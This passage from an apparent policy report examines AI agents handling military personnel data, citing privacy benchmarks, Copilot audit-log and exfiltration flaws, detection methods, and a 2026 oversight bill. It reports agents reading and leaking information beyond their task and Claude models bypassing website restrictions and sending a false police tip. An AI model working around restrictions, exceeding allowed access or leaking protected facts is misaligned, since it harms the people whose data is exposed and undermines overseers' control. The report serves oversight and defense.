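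The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared. The legal office showed the colonel the major's disciplinary file on the condition that the colonel use it to deal with the case. When the colonel's agent opened the file to rank candidates for deputy, only the condition had changed. Access software rarely checks the condition, so it approved the request. A model that accounted for why the colonel had the file might not have opened it.

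It is hard to decide what the norms are. Commanders may receive some health information that a civilian employer couldn't, so a model that has learned civilian norms could withhold too much from them, and one that defers to rank could reveal too much. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing clear cases, so their results provide little evidence about disputed ones.

### Opening more than the task needs

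*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests what information agents read, whether or not they repeat it. For each of 1,182 invented cases, the researchers decided in advance which information the task required. In one case, a user asks for a scholarship report in Word format, which contains everything the committee needs. A spreadsheet with the same name adds details of psychiatric treatment. An agent that also reads the spreadsheet fails. Nobody attacks or threatens the agent, unlike in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

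All ten agents failed some cases. Claude Sonnet 4 took in information outside the task in 52 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48 percent and GPT-5.1 in 21 percent. A small Llama model had the lowest rate, 7 percent, but it completed only 54 percent of its tasks, so the low rate was probably due in part to a lack of ability. Agents that finished more tasks also tended to open more than they needed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

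Agents did not reliably disclose less when sensitive text carried a confidentiality warning. After each task, the researchers questioned the agent about what it had seen. Five of the ten agents disclosed more in cases with a warning than in cases without one, by at least three percentage points, and three disclosed less. The two groups contained different cases, so the warning may not have caused the difference. But the result gives the Department little reason to expect a CUI marking inside a document to stop an agent from reading the rest of it.

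Agents also tend to pick tools with more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time, even though a more limited one would have worked. An agent that can search either one unit's records or the whole service's may therefore choose the wider search even when it needs only the unit's records.

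### Passing on what it has read

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks, such as reporting to a superior. In each task, the agent retrieved some facts that the recipient needed and some that the recipient shouldn't get. A model failed if its final message disclosed any fact that the recipient shouldn't get. Failure rates ranged from 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 51 percent for Grok-3, with GPT-5 at 28 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't separate the two kinds of facts well, since it also left out nearly half of what the recipients needed.

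Averaged over the nine models, agents disclosed something they shouldn't have in about 40 percent of messages to superiors and 21 percent of messages to subordinates. Much military staff work is sent to superiors, and the most senior people have the most power over someone's career.

The newest results come from October 2026. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, built 936 tasks across 11 workplace and consumer applications, including email, calendars and shared documents. They drew the limits on disclosure from seven laws and regulations, including the Privacy Act, but didn't show those rules to the agents. An agent failed if even one protected item reached someone who shouldn't have it. Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, of which these are five:

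| Model | Agent software | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Each of the 12 combinations completed more than 93 percent of the tasks, so the differences in leakage don't come from some agents failing to do the work. GenAI.mil offers models from OpenAI, Google and the makers of Grok, though not necessarily these versions or this software.

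The leak rates are far too high to apply to ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues ran every candidate task on another agent, which used an OpenAI model, and kept only the tasks on which that agent leaked information. They had also reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a complete, self-contained summary. The results are more useful for comparing agents, though the selection may have disadvantaged OpenAI's newer model relative to its competitors.

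One of the tasks closely resembles the colonel's. A recruiting coordinator asked an agent to send an engineering manager a complete update on job candidates, using the sources' wording. The manager was allowed to know each candidate's qualifications and stage in the process. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, also included a note from a background check that one candidate had disclosed a misdemeanor from 2017. The coordinator hadn't asked for the note but had asked for a complete update, which is a normal request for a staff summary.

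Agents protected well-known identifiers best. On average, they leaked credit-card information 17 percent of the time and Social Security numbers 29 percent, but personal preferences 85 percent and booking details 77 percent. They were also more careful with medical and financial records than with general personal information. A diagnosis in a formal record is therefore probably safer than room bookings and travel details, which an agent may treat as harmless even when they point to an affair.

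The repeated runs suggest that leaks depend more on the task than on luck. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5 percent chance of leaking on every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once in five runs on about 86 percent of the tasks. It actually did so on 46 percent, so the same tasks must have caused most of the leaks. An office that tests its common requests before connecting an agent could therefore find many of the risky ones.

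### Rules about who may know what

An organization could also give its access rules to the model and rely on the model to apply them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests this approach on models that turn questions into database queries. The model should answer if the user's role allows it and refuse otherwise, and the correct result is easy to check because the permissions are formally defined. The paper also describes an earlier test, OrgAccess, in which GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules applied at once. GPT-4.1 is now old, and current models probably handle such rules better.

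Personnel work normally combines several access rules. A clerk might be allowed to see leave records for one battalion, but not medical leave, and only while assigned there. Permission-filtered search applies such rules before the model receives anything, so it doesn't depend on the model to apply them correctly.

Asking a model whether it would respect a rule also doesn't establish that it will. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests whether nine agents send private details to tools that don't need them, cites earlier work showing that a model's stated judgment about privacy may not predict its behavior as an agent. If a supplier shows that its model correctly answers a question about medical confidentiality, that is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle medical information when it writes a duty roster.

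### Facts that an assistant remembers

Many assistants keep notes about their users and reuse them in later tasks, so a fact needed for one task stays available for all later ones. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 test, CIMemories, that measures how privacy violations accumulate when a model has this kind of memory.

A small risk per task can become large over many tasks. Suppose the colonel's assistant has saved a note about the sergeant's treatment for alcohol dependence, and there is a 1 percent chance that it will mention the treatment in each document it writes about the unit. Over 100 documents, the chance of at least one mention is 63 percent if the risks are independent. The repeated runs in *AgentCIScope* suggest that they aren't, and that most of the risk would come from a few kinds of document. For example, a letter recommending the sergeant for a night post is more likely to mention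 the treatment than an inventory of radios is.

Deleting the note after the roster is finished would remove this risk but would be somewhat less convenient. The original email would still be in the colonel's mailbox, where a new search could find it.

### An instruction compared with an outside check

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to respect privacy. With such an instruction in the *PrivacyPeek* tests, GPT-5.1 took in unneeded information in 12 percent of cases, down from 21 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36 percent, down from 48 percent. Every model given the instruction still took in unneeded information more than half as often as before.

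A check outside the agent worked much better. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran five models on 389 tasks using real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. They counted a leak when at least two of three AI judges found a protected fact in what the agent finally sent or posted.

| Protection | Tasks with a leak, averaged over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
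| A general instruction to protect privacy | 43.0% |
| A second model checking each outgoing message for contextual integrity | 17.8% |

The second model lists who is sending what to whom, about whom and for what purpose. It then lets the message through, replaces the sensitive details with something vaguer, or blocks it. The agents' average helpfulness score hardly changed, although in one task the second model made the message so vague that it no longer answered the question. Wang and Zhang also gave agents the second model's rules as plain instructions, and leakage stayed at about 41 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from enforcing the rules rather than stating them.

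The checker missed about 30 percent of the protected facts that the agents had read, which probably accounts for many of the remaining leaks. It also does not control what the agents read, and 74 percent of the protected facts reached them with the checker, compared with 79 percent without it. Some of this exposure was unavoidable, because a single email can contain both information that a task needs and information that it doesn't. No human had yet verified the AI judges' scores.

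The checker, like any review of output, also wouldn't have protected the major, because a ranking that never mentions the allegation doesn't count as a leak.

### Faults in workplace assistants

Products in use have also failed for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. In August 2025 the press reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could give users information from files without recording the access in the audit log. According to *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Microsoft fixed the fault but did not notify customers. Customers therefore didn't know that the logs they relied on might be incomplete.

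The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* describes a flaw, reported in 2026, that could have let an outside attacker steal emails and authentication codes through Copilot. The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it. The entry's AI-written commentary describes the flaw as having been exploited but names no victim and gives no evidence of an attack.

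Neither entry mentions the version of Copilot in the Department's cloud, so it is unclear whether the faults affected it. The logging fault matters even if that version was unaffected, because many safeguards for agents, including any later proof that an agent opened the major's file, depend on a complete log.

### When an agent works around a restriction

An agent that meets a limit and keeps going is more worrying than one that leaks a fact, which may only have misjudged what was relevant. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model couldn't finish its task and worked around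 a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cases show that a current model can try to get around a restriction without anyone telling it to. They came from one developer's tests and internal work, so they don't show how often an agent on a defense network would do the same.

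Detection was slow even at Anthropic, which studies its own models closely. In one case, a Claude model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. The police say Anthropic discovered this on September 28, ten weeks later. By then, the police had marked the tip as spam.

In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reports that Trump administration officials responded by saying they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address such incidents. Ghaffary doesn't say whether the requirement covers an agent that a government office runs for itself.

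### What would reveal similar conduct in the Department

The Department does not appear to have published a comparable review of its own agents. It could look for the same conduct in four ways:

- **Refused requests.** If software denies an agent a file and the agent then gets the same information from somewhere else, a reviewer should see both events together. One refusal followed by a message to the user is what a well-behaved agent should produce.
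- **Two sets of logs.** The file store can keep its own record of every read, separate from the assistant's. A read that appears in only one of them points to a logging fault like Copilot's.
- **Planted records.** A security office could create a disciplinary file for an officer who doesn't exist. No real task needs it, so a reviewer should look at every opening, though some will be innocent results of a broad search.
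- **Trial runs.** Before connecting an agent to live data, an office could run its usual requests several times on invented personnel records and see what the agent opens and repeats.

Small trials can't rule out rare failures. If an agent handles 300 varied test tasks without opening anything it shouldn't, the office can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below 1 percent. GenAI.mil's agents ran 1.1 million sessions in their first weeks, and 1 percent of those would be 11,000 sessions. Trials can therefore help the office reject a bad agent, but it has to keep monitoring an agent that passes after it goes into service.

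The colonel's agent had valid permissions, so refusals and mismatched logs would not have exposed it. Reviewers would therefore still have to compare what an agent opened with what its user asked for.

### What S. 4656 would require

S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would make some AI incidents reportable. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the latest action recorded in the introduced text is its referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

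The bill would require companies that supply the most advanced models to the Department to report some incidents within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights or the poisoning of its training data. They would have seven days to report newly discovered weaknesses and worrying behavior, including "unauthorized autonomous action". The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of both houses. The same deadline would apply to incidents that the Department discovers itself.

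Working around a restriction to reach personnel files might well be reportable if it posed a significant risk to the Department's operations, personnel or systems and the company hadn't already disclosed it. What the colonel's agent did probably wouldn't be, because it had permission to open the file. The bill's provision on failed access controls doesn't clearly cover the case either, since it concerns misuse of AI models and systems, not of the records they read. The company might also not know about the incident if it can't see what its model does on a defense network, and the reporting rules wouldn't require anyone to tell the major.

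A separate section goes further than the reporting rules and would bar the Department from using AI to analyze information about US persons in the United States for certain purposes, such as linking a person's identity across datasets, mapping their associations or giving them a "predictive assessment". The exceptions include cybersecurity, counterintelligence against a specific threat, and informed consent.

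The section has no exception for personnel administration. Read broadly, it could stop an agent from matching a sergeant's pay and leave records to correct a wage error, and ranking candidates for deputy might count as a predictive assessment. On a narrower reading, it wouldn't cover the agent that inferred an affair from the rosters, because the colonel's purpose was to fill the night shift. The Department might argue that its staff consented through their computer user agreements, but it would have to show that people who clicked "OK" on a monitoring notice gave informed consent to this use of their data.
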